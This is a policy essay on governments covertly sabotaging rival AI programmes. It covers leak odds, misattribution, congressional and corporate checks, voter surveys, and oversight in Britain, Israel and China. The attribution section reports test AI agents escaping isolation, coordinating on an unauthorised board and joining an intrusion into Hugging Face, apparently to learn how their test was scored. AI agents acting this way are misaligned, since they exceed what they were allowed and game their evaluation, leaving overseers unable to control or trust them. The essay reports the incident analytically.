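The victim can also make an operation public. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security said it had solid evidence that the NSA had infiltrated the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's official time. Banks, power grids and telephone networks need accurate time. According to the ministry, the NSA began in March 2022 by exploiting a flaw in a foreign brand of mobile phone to spy on the centre's staff, and in April 2023 started using stolen passwords to get into its computers. Between August 2023 and June 2024 the NSA allegedly used 42 hacking tools and tried to reach the precise timing system so that it could disrupt the system later.

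The accusation is plausible, since the NSA would have obvious reasons to want access to the centre, and the dates and list of tools make it more specific than most. But outsiders cannot confirm from the public evidence that the NSA was responsible, and China had a motive for publishing. It was in a trade dispute with the United States, and President Trump was due to meet President Xi at the end of the month.

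If the ministry's dates are right, at least 16 months passed between the last intrusion it described and the announcement. Investigators may have needed that time, or Beijing may have waited for a useful moment. Publishing revealed to the attackers which of their tools China had found, but it also let Beijing present itself as a victim when Washington was accusing it of similar intrusions.

This may not be strong evidence against Carson's idea that rivals help to keep each other's secrets. China announced an intrusion and a threat of future damage, but did not say that the clocks had failed, so it could complain without looking weak if it did not retaliate. It might have been much more reluctant to announce that the Americans had ruined its best AI model.

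### How likely a leak is

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) gives a simple model of how likely insiders are to expose a secret. If N people know the secret and each has a small chance p of exposing it in any year, the expected number of exposures over t years is roughly pNt. If exposures are independent and happen at a constant rate, the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−pNt).

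Suppose 2,000 people know about an AI sabotage programme that lasts five years. If p, each person's yearly chance of exposing it, is 4 in a million, pNt is 0.04 and the chance of exposure is about 4 per cent. If p is ten times higher, the chance is about 33 per cent, or about 32 per cent using Grimes's unsimplified formula.

| Yearly chance that one person exposes the secret | 200 people, 5 years | 2,000 people, 5 years | 2,000 people, 20 years |
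|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in a million | 0.4% | 4% | 15% |
| 40 in a million | 4% | 33% | 80% |
| 245 in a million | 22% | 91% | Over 99% |

Grimes estimated p from three scandals by assuming that each had at least a 50 per cent chance of coming out by the time it did. His lowest estimate, 4.09 in a million, comes from PRISM, the NSA internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis, gave 4.20 in a million. Misconduct at the FBI's forensic laboratory gave 245 in a million, about 60 times the lowest. Grimes chose the lowest figure so as to assume conspirators were good at keeping secrets, which makes it a lower bound rather than a best guess.

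Readers began criticising the mathematics within days. In March 2016 Grimes published a *Correction* to his equations for secrets in which the number of people involved changes over time. The correction does not affect the figures above, which assume a constant number of people, or the estimates of p.

The more serious problem, which Hagen (2022) points out in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, is that Grimes used only secrets that came out, and nobody knows how many similar secrets are still safe. Suppose ten programmes of the same size ran for the same time and only one leaked. The chance of a leak would be about 10 per cent, but Grimes would count only the programme that leaked and assume a chance of at least 50 per cent. The resulting estimate of p would be more than six times too high.

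Hagen also identifies an error in the opposite direction. Grimes counted all 30,000 NSA employees as knowing about PRISM. If only one in a hundred did, the estimate of p for those who knew would be 100 times higher. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. The model is therefore useful for seeing how the risk grows with time and the number of people who know, but not for predicting when a particular programme will leak.

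It also leaves out discovery by outsiders. If security companies and the victim together had a 10 per cent chance each year of finding the malware and identifying its sponsor, the chance over five years would be 41 per cent, ten times the risk from insiders at the lowest value of p.

A leak may also come too late to matter. Even if each insider had a 40 in a million chance of exposing an operation each year, 2,000 insiders would have only a 4 per cent chance of exposing it during a six-month training run. It is much easier for a government to hide its role until the run has failed than to hide it forever.

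### Mistaking an accident for an attack

Investigators can misread an attack even when they have plenty of evidence. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into Pentagon computers. Some officials suspected Iraq. The culprits turned out to be two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had advised them.

AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own, make this kind of mistake more likely. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers, disclosed that somebody had broken into its systems. Four days later, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company found that its own agents had probably done it. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could hack. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated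 and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored.

Before OpenAI's discovery, an outside investigator would have seen a large, coordinated attack on a company that much of the AI industry relies on, which is roughly what state sabotage might look like. If the agents had attacked a Chinese developer instead, the best evidence that it was an accident would have been in the records of an American company that also works for the US government. Beijing would have had little reason to trust those records.

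Coordination used to be a fairly good sign of a well-resourced attacker. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten serious intrusions at AI companies is state sabotage, and that 80 per cent of those look highly coordinated, compared with 5 per cent of the others. A highly coordinated attack would then have a 64 per cent chance of being state sabotage. If AI agents raise the share of other intrusions that look highly coordinated from 5 to 30 per cent, that chance falls to 23 per cent. Investigators who keep treating coordination as a sign of state sabotage will therefore blame governments too often.

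A government could also sabotage a rival and blame runaway agents, an excuse that would be easier to believe after the Hugging Face attack. Attackers already plant false evidence. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained forged clues pointing to North Korea, but the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers. A victim may also not realise it was attacked, as when managers at Natanz blamed human error for the damage Stuxnet caused.

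A mistaken accusation could be more dangerous than a missed attack, because the accused country has no sabotage to stop. If the United States does sabotage Chinese AI, its denials after a genuine accident will also be less convincing.

### What secrecy costs

Voters cannot judge an operation they do not know about. They cannot ask how much time it gained, whether it hit hospitals that shared the data centre, or whether the government had tried talking to the rival first. They may also misunderstand the rival's response. If China responded to secret American sabotage by shutting down a data centre in Virginia, most Americans would see an unprovoked attack and might support retaliation they would have opposed had they known about the sabotage.

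Selective leaks can win public support for secret operations without giving voters a full account of them. Cormac and Aldrich describe how unnamed American officials gave journalists information about CIA drone strikes in Yemen, probably with White House approval. The public learned just enough to support the strikes, while independent groups struggled to get details of civilian casualties and the legal reasoning. Voters would probably learn about AI sabotage in the same way, and hear more about its successes than its failures.

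Secrecy can also keep leaders from learning about problems until it is too late. Before the Bay of Pigs, the CIA's operations staff kept the plan from most of the agency's analysts. Kennedy believed that if the landing failed, the invaders could escape into the mountains and fight as guerrillas, but the mountains were about 80 miles away, beyond a swamp. Many of the people who could judge the importance of a particular AI training run work for private companies and could not see a plan to sabotage it.

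Secrecy could also harm the sponsoring state's own companies. Many American businesses use Chinese AI models whose weights anyone can download. If the CIA had corrupted one of these models, the government could not easily warn the businesses using it without revealing the operation.

Some secrecy may still serve voters, for instance if it keeps a public dispute between two nuclear powers from escalating into war. But the risk of leaks is a weak reason for telling only the Gang of Eight rather than both intelligence committees, which together have roughly 40 members. In the example with 2,000 insiders and p at 40 in a million, adding 40 people raises the five-year risk of exposure by only about half a percentage point. Even if each were ten times as likely to leak as the other insiders, it would rise by only about five points.

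## What legislators, companies and voters can stop

Most voters and most members of Congress cannot stop an attack on a foreign AI programme before it begins, because they do not know about it. But a few legislators may hear about it in advance, and the government may need a company's help. Those legislators or that company might stop the attack, delay it or persuade the government to do it differently.

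### Private objections and bans on spending

The intelligence committees cannot veto a president's finding, but their members can object to it in private. TIME reported in October 2004 that the George W. Bush administration had scaled back a secret plan to help its favoured candidates in Iraq's election after Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic leader in the House, and other legislators objected. Such objections rarely become public, so nobody can say how often they work.

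Congress can also refuse to pay, as it did over Angola. In July 1975 President Ford approved secret CIA support for two groups that were fighting the Soviet-backed MPLA for control of the country. By the end of the year the CIA had spent about $32 million, the press had found out, and the administration needed more money. The Senate voted 54 to 22 in December to bar further spending, and the House agreed by 323 to 99 in January. Ford signed the ban because Congress had attached it to the defence budget. An amendment by Senator Dick Clark extended the ban in June 1976, and it stayed in force until Congress repealed it in 1985. Within months of the repeal, President Reagan secretly began arming one of the two groups.

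The ban stopped the CIA's operation in Angola for about a decade. But Cuban troops had arrived and the MPLA was already winning by the time it took effect, so we can't tell from the ban whether the operation could have succeeded.

Congress had less success in Nicaragua, where the CIA was supporting the Contra rebels. The first Boland amendment, which passed the House 411–0 in December 1982, barred the CIA and the Pentagon from spending money for the purpose of overthrowing Nicaragua's government. The Reagan administration kept supporting the Contras, saying its purpose was to stop weapons from reaching rebels in El Salvador.

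In early 1984 the CIA sabotaged Nicaragua's harbours by having mines laid in them. Senator Barry Goldwater, the Republican who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, complained that the agency had not properly informed him. The Senate voted 84 to 12 to condemn the mining, and that October Congress barred the CIA, the Pentagon and any other agency "involved in intelligence activities" from spending money on the Contras' war.

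White House staff then took over. They claimed that the ban did not apply to the National Security Council because it was not an intelligence agency. Saudi Arabia gave the Contras $32 million, and nearly $4 million came from the secret arms sales to Iran. The ban changed who ran the operation and who paid for it, but the war continued. Two years after the ban, Congress approved $100 million for the Contras.

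Both operations needed new money every year because armies have to be fed and armed. A cyberattack on a data centre mostly uses staff and tools the government has already paid for, so by the time Congress hears about the attack there may be little left to cut. A ban would work better if Congress passed it before an attack. Congress could, for instance, bar spending on peacetime attacks on civilian data centres, or change the 2018 law so that a secret military cyberattack on one requires a finding. The president could veto either measure unless Congress attached it to a bill the president needed. A public ban would also reassure the rival, which some legislators would see as a reason to vote against it.

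### War-powers votes

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to notify Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and generally to withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress authorises the action. Members can also force votes on ending the hostilities sooner, as they did repeatedly in 2025 and 2026.

| Date | Subject | Senate vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Iran, after American strikes on its nuclear sites | 47–53 | Failed |
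| October 2025 | Strikes on boats allegedly carrying drugs | 48–51 | Failed |
| November 2025 | Possible attacks on Venezuela | 49–51 | Failed |
| May 2026 | War with Iran | 50–47 | Advanced, then stalled |
| 16 June 2026 | War with Iran | 47–48 | Failed |
| 24 September 2026 | War with Iran | 49–50 | Failed |
| November 2026 | War with Iran | 48–51 | Failed |

Absences decided some of these votes. DeCamp (2026) reports in *Senate Fails To Advance Iran War Powers Resolution* that the same four Republicans supported both the May measure and the one that failed on 16 June.

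The Senate adopted one resolution against the Iran war in June 2026, but the war went on. CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate* explains that it was a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature. The 1973 war powers law requires the president to withdraw forces if Congress directs it by concurrent resolution, but administrations of both parties have argued that this requirement is unconstitutional. A joint resolution would have had the force of law, but President Trump could have vetoed it, and Congress would have needed two-thirds of both houses to override him.

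Trump clashed with Republican senators at a lunch the day after they lost that vote, and a separate measure then failed because some of them changed sides. The next measure came in November, after an election in which Republicans suffered sweeping losses and voters named the war among their main concerns. It got one vote fewer than the September measure. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican who had supported the September measure, voted against the November one because "it's just a statement from Congress".

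Votes in Congress to stop an attack would matter more if the United States openly bombed a rival's data centres than if it secretly sabotaged them. Senators would know the facts of an open attack and could debate them, and a long bombing campaign would give them time to vote. A senator who learned of a covert attack in a classified briefing could not tell colleagues on the Senate floor why they should stop it.

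The law also covers only hostilities involving the armed forces, so a CIA operation would probably fall outside it, and a military cyberattack might too. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that months of air strikes on Libya were not hostilities in the legal sense, partly because American forces were in little danger, and hackers at a base in Maryland would be in even less danger.

### Companies whose help the government needs

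Governments can do a good deal of sabotage without any company's cooperation. The NSA did not need Cisco's permission to intercept its routers. But cooperation could make some operations much easier. A software supplier could send a faulty update to a single customer, and a cloud provider could slow down the computers a rival rents. An AI developer's engineers could suggest small errors that would spoil a training run without attracting attention.

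If the company refuses, the government can try to get access another way, perhaps by recruiting an employee or hacking the company's systems. That takes time and raises the risk of discovery. A refusal mostly changes the government's method, but it could stop an operation if only one company has the necessary access or if the delay lasts until the rival's training run is over.

Companies have good commercial reasons to refuse to help with sabotage. In 2023 China cited security risks and barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory chips from Micron, an American company. Micron said the ban endangered about half of its sales to customers based in China. China published no evidence against Micron, and many Americans saw the ban as retaliation for export controls. If Beijing had proof that an American company had helped to sabotage a Chinese AI programme, it could presumably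 go much further. A company with data centres abroad also has to consider physical attacks like Iran's on Amazon.

A company that refuses to help with sabotage may still face retaliation, because the rival state may not know or care which company helped. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure other countries about its use of powerful AI, notes that the Pentagon has awarded contracts worth up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. China might reasonably doubt any of these companies that denied involvement in an attack.

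Employees can also push a company to refuse. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew its contract, but the Pentagon continued the project with other companies. The protesters knew what the project was for, but engineers asked to supply one component of a secret operation probably wouldn't know its purpose.

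### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's refusal in early 2026 to accept the Pentagon's terms for using its Claude models shows fairly well what a company can achieve by refusing. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The published accounts of the dispute do not mention sabotage of foreign AI.

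After the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and he made the formal decision on 3 March. He relied on two laws, and the company challenged the designation in separate courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled against the Pentagon under one of the laws. She found that the law required a bad motive on the company's part, and that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism.

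On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The judges did not think this law required a bad motive, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, but wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Steptoe adds that the judges considered the Pentagon's concern reasonable because Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and because Anthropic had said a potential military operation would break its terms of use.

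The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors from using it in their work for the department, but it does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

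Anthropic could refuse to help with particular uses of its own model, but it could not stop the Pentagon from using another company's model for them. The Pentagon could make the refusal expensive, and other companies will have noticed. But losing a supplier may hurt the government too. Seventeen former national security officials who supported Anthropic in court pointed to the Pentagon's continued interest in Claude Mythos, which has advanced hacking abilities. A company's refusal might seriously delay a cyber operation if its model were far better at hacking than any other, but it would probably make little difference if several companies had similar models.

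A covert action with a valid finding is lawful under American law, so a company that accepted the phrase "all lawful uses" would presumably have agreed to let its model help with sabotage carried out that way. The company might never find out, because the government would have little reason to tell a supplier what a classified operation was for.

### What surveys suggest about voters

Polls suggest that Americans dislike covert action, but experiments suggest that they care much more about whether an operation works than whether it is secret. *Why So Secretive?* (Myrick, 2020) reports three survey experiments from November 2018, each with about 1,000 American adults. Respondents read about two invented foreign crises, one involving a dictator who tortured his people, in which the US government intervened, for example by sending weapons or a small military force to help rebels. Some descriptions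 said that the government had told the public, and others said that it had kept the operation completely secret.

Respondents rated the government's actions from 1 (strong disapproval) to 7 (strong approval). They then learned whether the operation had succeeded after a year and gave a second rating. The table shows by how many points secrecy and success raised or lowered the average rating.

| Experiment | Secrecy, before the outcome was known | Secrecy, after the outcome was known | Success rather than failure |
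|---|---|---|---|
| 1: weapons and money, or a military force | −0.60 | −0.16 | +1.20 |
| 2: some respondents read that over 80% of the public opposed intervention | −0.57 | −0.29 | +1.21 |
| 3: experts agreed that secrecy would not affect the outcome | −0.89 | −0.55 | +1.19 |

In the first experiment, a secret success scored about 4.2 on average and a public failure about 3.2. Respondents minded secrecy most when it had no military purpose, but even then success mattered more than twice as much to them. Reading about strong public opposition lowered their approval of an operation, but secrecy did not clearly strengthen that effect.

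A president would have little to fear from exposure of a successful attack if voters judged AI sabotage the same way, but they might not. Myrick's respondents knew whether the dictator had fallen, and they read that no American had died. With AI sabotage, even the attacker might not know how much time it had gained, and a rival like China could retaliate against the United States, in which case voters might judge the attack mainly by the retaliation.

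A 2012 poll that Myrick discusses asked about a closer parallel, how far the United States should go to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. The answers ranged from doing nothing to military action. More of the 1,000 respondents chose military action than covert action, but on such a scale, those who chose military action may well have accepted covert action too.

Researchers studying cyberattacks have mostly asked Americans how they would respond as victims. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider described hypothetical attacks on the United States and varied whether the enemy used cyber, conventional or nuclear means. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with military force against a cyberattack than against a conventional or nuclear attack, even when the effects were comparable. In a separate experiment,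 reported in *Warring from the virtual to the real* by Kreps and Das, support for retaliatory air strikes was much higher if a cyberattack had killed Americans than if it had caused only economic damage. Agreement between the two parties about who was responsible also raised support, but by less.

The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes another survey experiment, in which 800 people recruited online chose how to respond in a crisis. About 52 per cent chose to de-escalate, 30 per cent preferred a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 per cent wanted to escalate with offensive action. This suggests that many Americans would accept a restrained response to Chinese cyber retaliation, at least if nobody died. It is weaker evidence of whether they would support attacking first, and no evidence of how the Chinese public would react.

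None of these surveys asked whether people would support an attack on a rival's AI programme, and no well-known poll seems to have done so. The answer would probably depend heavily on the wording, since "stopping China from building a dangerous superintelligence" sounds much better than "secretly attacking a Chinese company".

*Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) reports two survey experiments on selective leaks by unnamed officials, using nationally representative samples. Such leaks can increase support for military force because people take them as a sign that the operation is succeeding.

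Even voters who strongly oppose an operation may get to vote too late to stop it. The Iran war began in late February 2026, more than eight months before the midterm elections. Scripps News' *Senate rejects war powers resolution aimed at rebuking Trump over Iran war* reports that by September broad majorities thought the war had hurt American interests and was not worth its costs. Eight months is long enough for a government to sabotage a six-month training run from start to finish.

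### Domestic pressure to attack

Domestic politics can also push a president towards sabotage. In October 1960, John F. Kennedy's presidential campaign staff accused the Eisenhower administration of doing too little to help Cuban exiles fight Fidel Castro. His opponent, Vice President Nixon, knew that the CIA was already training exiles but could not say so. Kennedy won and inherited the plan for what became the Bay of Pigs invasion. The CIA's director, Allen Dulles, warned him that if he cancelled it, the exiles would go home and tell everyone that the United States had lost its nerve.

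A president who had promised to beat China to superintelligence could face similar pressure. If American hackers had already spent a year getting into a Chinese developer's network, officials could say that the president was wasting the country's best opportunity. If China then pulled ahead, someone might leak that the president had turned down a plan to stop it.

Leaders may also overestimate how far ahead the rival is. Kennedy's campaign warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but by late 1961 American intelligence had concluded that the United States was well ahead. Analysts then could count Soviet missiles in satellite photographs. American intelligence has no comparable way to measure a Chinese AI developer's progress, so an exaggerated estimate could go uncorrected for longer.

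American AI companies have reasons to emphasise the race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) shows how thoroughly they described AI as a national security issue in their advice to the government on its AI Action Plan. Google, for example, wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a "global AI competition". The companies wanted helpful policies at home and were not asking for attacks on Chinese laboratories. But a politician who accepts that the race will decide the country's future may struggle to explain why sabotage should be ruled out.

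*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against racing to superintelligence, quotes a prediction that a state falling behind "will likely feel justified in launching" attacks if no treaty protects it from the leader's AI. The paper mainly discusses attacks on an American project, but an American president who believed that China was about to win could reason the same way.

Electoral pressure driven by fear of losing to China seems more likely to produce visible measures first, and sabotage only if those appear to be failing. A president who wants to look tough on China can announce stricter export controls or spend more on American data centres and take the credit immediately, while secret sabotage earns no votes unless it becomes public.

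### Do limits at home just make sabotage smaller and harder to trace?

Angola suggests that domestic limits can stop covert operations. The CIA's operation there ended after Congress banned it, and the United States did not start another until Congress repealed the ban. Nicaragua seems to support those who argue that such limits do not reduce sabotage at all and only push leaders towards smaller and more deniable operations, because the Reagan administration responded to the ban on aiding the Contras by hiding its support more carefully.

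Smith's *Secret but Constrained* (2019) compared American military force with operations that the CIA began during the Cold War. It found no sign that presidents used covert operations as a substitute when Congress made open force more difficult. Presidents were significantly less likely to start covert operations when the other party controlled Congress. After Congress strengthened its oversight in 1975, the constraints became more similar whichever party was in control, which Smith attributes to the minority party's better access to information.

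This is good evidence that opposition in Congress can prevent covert operations as well as change them. But Smith could count only operations that later became known. If presidents who faced a hostile Congress chose operations that were easier to hide, historians may have missed more of them, and the drop would look larger than it was. Cold War operations also tended to need more people and money than a cyberattack does, so legislators had more chances to notice them and more money to cut.

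A president also has no need to avoid limits on open force unless they are strong, and the failed votes on Iran suggest that they often are not. Congress did not stop the war even after the reported strike on Sharif University's data centre. A president who can bomb a weak country openly has little domestic reason to sabotage it secretly. Against China, the main reason for secrecy would be fear of war, which would remain even if Congress approved of the attack.

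Legislators, companies and voters probably have the least influence over preparations for sabotage. American hackers can enter a Chinese developer's network to gather intelligence without a presidential finding and usually without a company's help, and the public is unlikely to hear of it. Stricter rules on sabotage might therefore reduce attacks without much reducing intrusions. The developer would find the intrusions just as alarming, because it could not tell whether the hackers had come to spy or to prepare an attack.

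## Limits on covert action in Britain, Israel and China

A US president normally has to report a covert action to at least eight members of Congress before it begins. Britain, Israel and China have no publicly known equivalent. In all three, a few people inside the executive can approve a hidden attack on a foreign AI programme without telling any legislator first. The three countries differ more in who can find out afterwards and what happens to those responsible if the attack goes wrong.

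None of the three countries is known to have covertly sabotaged a foreign AI programme, so the evidence on limits comes from their general rules on covert action and from operations against other targets.

### Britain: one minister's signature

Section 7 of the *Intelligence Services Act 1994* allows a secretary of state, normally the foreign secretary, to authorise acts abroad by MI6, the foreign intelligence service, or GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The authorisation removes any criminal or civil liability in Britain for an act such as hacking into a foreign AI data centre to switch off its cooling, though the attack would presumably still be a crime in the country where it took place. Since 2001 section 7 has also covered people in Britain who interfere with equipment they believe to be abroad.

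Before signing an authorisation, the minister must be satisfied that the attack is necessary for one of the agency's functions and that its likely consequences are reasonable. Those functions serve national security, the fight against serious crime and Britain's economic well-being. In principle, a minister could therefore authorise sabotage partly to protect British industry. An authorisation lasts six months and the minister can renew it. In an urgent case a senior official can sign with the minister's express agreement, but that authorisation expires after five working days.

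Hacking to collect information often comes under a different law, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which requires an equipment interference warrant. A minister issues the warrant and a senior judge approves it. If the aim is to read the messages of a member of Parliament, the prime minister must approve it too. Reading one MP's messages can therefore take three approvals, while damaging a foreign data centre might legally need only one. The stricter rules exist mainly to protect people's privacy. In practice, a foreign secretary would surely consult the prime minister before attacking a major power's leading AI company.

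The National Cyber Force would probably carry out a British attack on a foreign AI programme. Britain created the force in 2020 with staff from GCHQ, MI6 and the Ministry of Defence, and the foreign and defence secretaries are jointly accountable for it. The force's *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023) describes covert operations that degrade or disable an adversary's technology. It explains that degrading a system over a period often achieves more, because the adversary may quickly replace one that fails completely. The same reasoning would favour quietly spoiling a training run over cutting off a data centre's power. The force also admits that the effects of covert operations are often very hard to measure, and it generally does not acknowledge them. Parliament would therefore find it hardest to notice or evaluate the kind of sabotage that Britain has publicly said it prefers.

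### What British overseers can see

The prime minister nominates the nine members of the Intelligence and Security Committee, who come from both houses of Parliament. Under the *Justice and Security Act 2013*, the committee can examine an operation if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is over and is of significant national interest. It can also do so if the prime minister asks, or if the agencies or a government department volunteer the information. In July 2025 the committee said it had looked at current operations on "numerous occasions" with ministers' agreement. But it has no right to demand information about them, and ministers do not have to tell it when they sign an authorisation under section 7 of the *Intelligence Services Act 1994*.

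The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) says that a lack of staff, an outdated remit and Cabinet Office interference had at times left the committee unable to perform its statutory functions. In 2013 the government had agreed to give it about 15 staff and £1.84 million a year. By 2024/25 it had £1.425 million and funding for nine staff, although the organisations it oversees were spending £3 billion a year more than in 2014. Its staff worked for the Cabinet Office, parts of which the committee is supposed to oversee.

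The Intelligence and Security Committee ceased to exist when Parliament dissolved on 30 May 2024, and Parliament did not appoint a new one until 16 December. A minister could have authorised a six-month operation in early June, and it would have finished before a new committee could ask about it.

The committee was arguing for a bigger budget, so it had reason to stress its difficulties, and the government has since promised more money and staff. But the gap in 2024 is documented. The National Cyber Force calls Britain's oversight of cyber operations among the strongest in the world. That may be true of the law, but it seems to overstate how well Parliament's part of the oversight was working.

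The office of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner (IPCO), led by a senior judge, inspects section 7 authorisations after ministers have signed them and can examine the legal advice behind them. In November 2023 its inspectors found that some applications cited Foreign Office documents the inspectors had not seen. The Foreign Office refused to hand these over, and the foreign secretary confirmed the refusal on 3 July 2024, the day before a general election. According to the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2024*, no public authority had ever refused the commissioner a document before. The commissioner formally demanded the documents from the new foreign secretary and received them in September.

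The commissioner won, which is reasonable evidence that ministers cannot easily ignore him. But it took about ten months, longer than most training runs, and the release came after a change of government, so we can't tell whether the previous foreign secretary would eventually have given in.

British officials have avoided trial for their part in a secret operation that went badly wrong. In 2004 MI6 helped the CIA deliver Abdel Hakim Belhaj, an opponent of Libya's ruler Muammar Gaddafi, and his pregnant wife to Libya, where Belhaj spent six years in prison. The British role came out only because in 2011 people searching abandoned offices in Tripoli found letters about it. Prosecutors decided in 2016 not to charge a senior MI6 officer, although they concluded that he had sought political authority for some of his actions. The government apologised in 2018. That year the Intelligence and Security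 Committee cut short its inquiry into the mistreatment of detainees because the prime minister would not let it question the officers it wanted to hear from.

Judges can be harder to put off. In July 2026 the commissioner published an IPCO investigation into how MI5, the domestic security service, had given false evidence to the High Court and another tribunal. The judges were involved because the government had sought an injunction against the BBC over a story about an MI5 agent, and the agent's former partner had separately brought a claim against MI5. But a covert attack on a foreign AI developer might never reach a British court, since the developer is unlikely to sue if it doesn't know who attacked it.

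The government can also try to keep failures out of the press. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, an official who leaks faces up to two years in prison. In 2023 ministers obtained a court order that for nearly two years stopped journalists from reporting that the Ministry of Defence had leaked the details of thousands of Afghans who wanted to move to Britain. The Defence Committee found in *Afghan allies left in danger by years of delay* that this secrecy displaced normal scrutiny by Parliament, auditors and the public. The leak was an administrative blunder, and the government would presumably try at least as hard to hide a failed covert attack.

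### Israel: the prime minister and Mossad

Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, answers directly to the prime minister. Israel passed a law in 2002 to govern Shin Bet, its domestic security service, but as of 2025 had none for Mossad, which operates under the government's general powers. No published rule therefore specifies when a prime minister must consult anyone about sabotage abroad. Israel's Basic Law does require a decision by the government, or by the smaller security cabinet, before a significant military operation that is almost certain to lead to war, but covertly corrupting a foreign developer's data would fall far below that threshold.

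Senior officials have sometimes been the most effective opponents of an attack. According to a 2012 Israeli television report, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and Defence Minister Ehud Barak ordered the armed forces in 2010 to prepare to strike Iran at short notice. The army's chief of staff and Meir Dagan, the head of Mossad, objected, and Dagan reportedly said that the two men were trying to start a war illegally, without the cabinet. The strike did not happen, but Barak blamed this on the army not being ready, so the objections may not have been decisive. Dagan preferred to attack Iran's nuclear programme through sabotage and assassination, which suggests that officials may stop an open attack by recommending covert action instead.

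A subcommittee of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, oversees the intelligence services. It has no known power to veto an operation. It meets in secret, so outsiders can't judge how often prime ministers tell it about sabotage in advance, or whether its members' objections have ever changed a plan.

Israel has a military censor who can ban or alter reports on security matters. In 1989 the Supreme Court overruled the censor's decision to cut criticism of the head of Mossad from a newspaper article, and limited censorship to material nearly certain to cause real harm to state security. In 2024 the censor banned 1,635 articles and cut parts of another 6,265, according to +972 Magazine. Journalists often get around the censor by quoting foreign media. Israelis therefore learn a good deal about what Mossad has probably done, but their government rarely has to confirm or defend it.

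### A public that accepts covert action

Many Israelis support attacks on enemies' weapons programmes. In a survey by the Israel Democracy Institute during the June 2025 war, about 70 per cent of Israelis, and 82 per cent of Jewish Israelis, supported the attack on Iran. The attack was open, and Iranian missiles were hitting Israeli cities at the time, so the survey is only indirect evidence of support for covert action in peacetime. But Israeli leaders clearly believe that successful operations are popular. In 2018 Netanyahu went on television to show files that Mossad had stolen from a warehouse in Tehran. After an explosion cut the power at Natanz in April 2021, Israeli media quoted intelligence sources who said Mossad was responsible, and the defence minister, Benny Gantz, demanded an investigation into the leaks.

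In a country like this, a leader has less reason to fear that voters will discover an operation and more reason to fear that it will fail. Exposure may even help the leader, though it could endanger agents abroad or make the victim feel obliged to retaliate. Voters who accept covert action in principle are also unlikely to press for stricter rules on approving it.

Failed covert operations have ended careers. In 1954 Israeli military intelligence had a group of Egyptian Jews plant bombs in Cairo and Alexandria, including in American libraries, hoping to persuade Britain to keep its troops at the Suez Canal. Egypt caught the group and hanged two of its members. Israel's prime minister, Moshe Sharett, had not known of the plan. An inquiry could not establish whether the defence minister, Pinhas Lavon, or the head of military intelligence had given the order. Lavon resigned, and for years censorship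 kept the reason from the Israeli public.

In 1997 Mossad agents in Jordan poisoned Khaled Mashal, a leader of the Palestinian group Hamas. Jordan caught two of them, and Israel had to supply the antidote and release Hamas's founder from prison. A commission mostly blamed Mossad, whose head resigned the following year after another operation failed in Switzerland. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, who had approved the poisoning, stayed in office.

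Normally the government also decides whether to set up a state commission of inquiry, though the president of the Supreme Court chooses its members. For more than two years after the Hamas attack of October 2023, Netanyahu's government refused to set one up.

Punishing failure would be a weak limit on AI sabotage. The Mashal operation failed publicly, but if Mossad tried to spoil a training run and the model turned out well, the public would probably never learn of the attempt.

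### China: party control

China's Ministry of State Security is formally part of the government, but the Communist Party controls it. Martin notes that the ministry reports to the party's top political-legal body. The minister, Chen Yixin, is also the ministry's party secretary. The ministry is also under the Central National Security Commission, which the party created in 2013 and Xi Jinping chairs. Military hackers have a separate chain of command through the Central Military Commission, which Xi also chairs.

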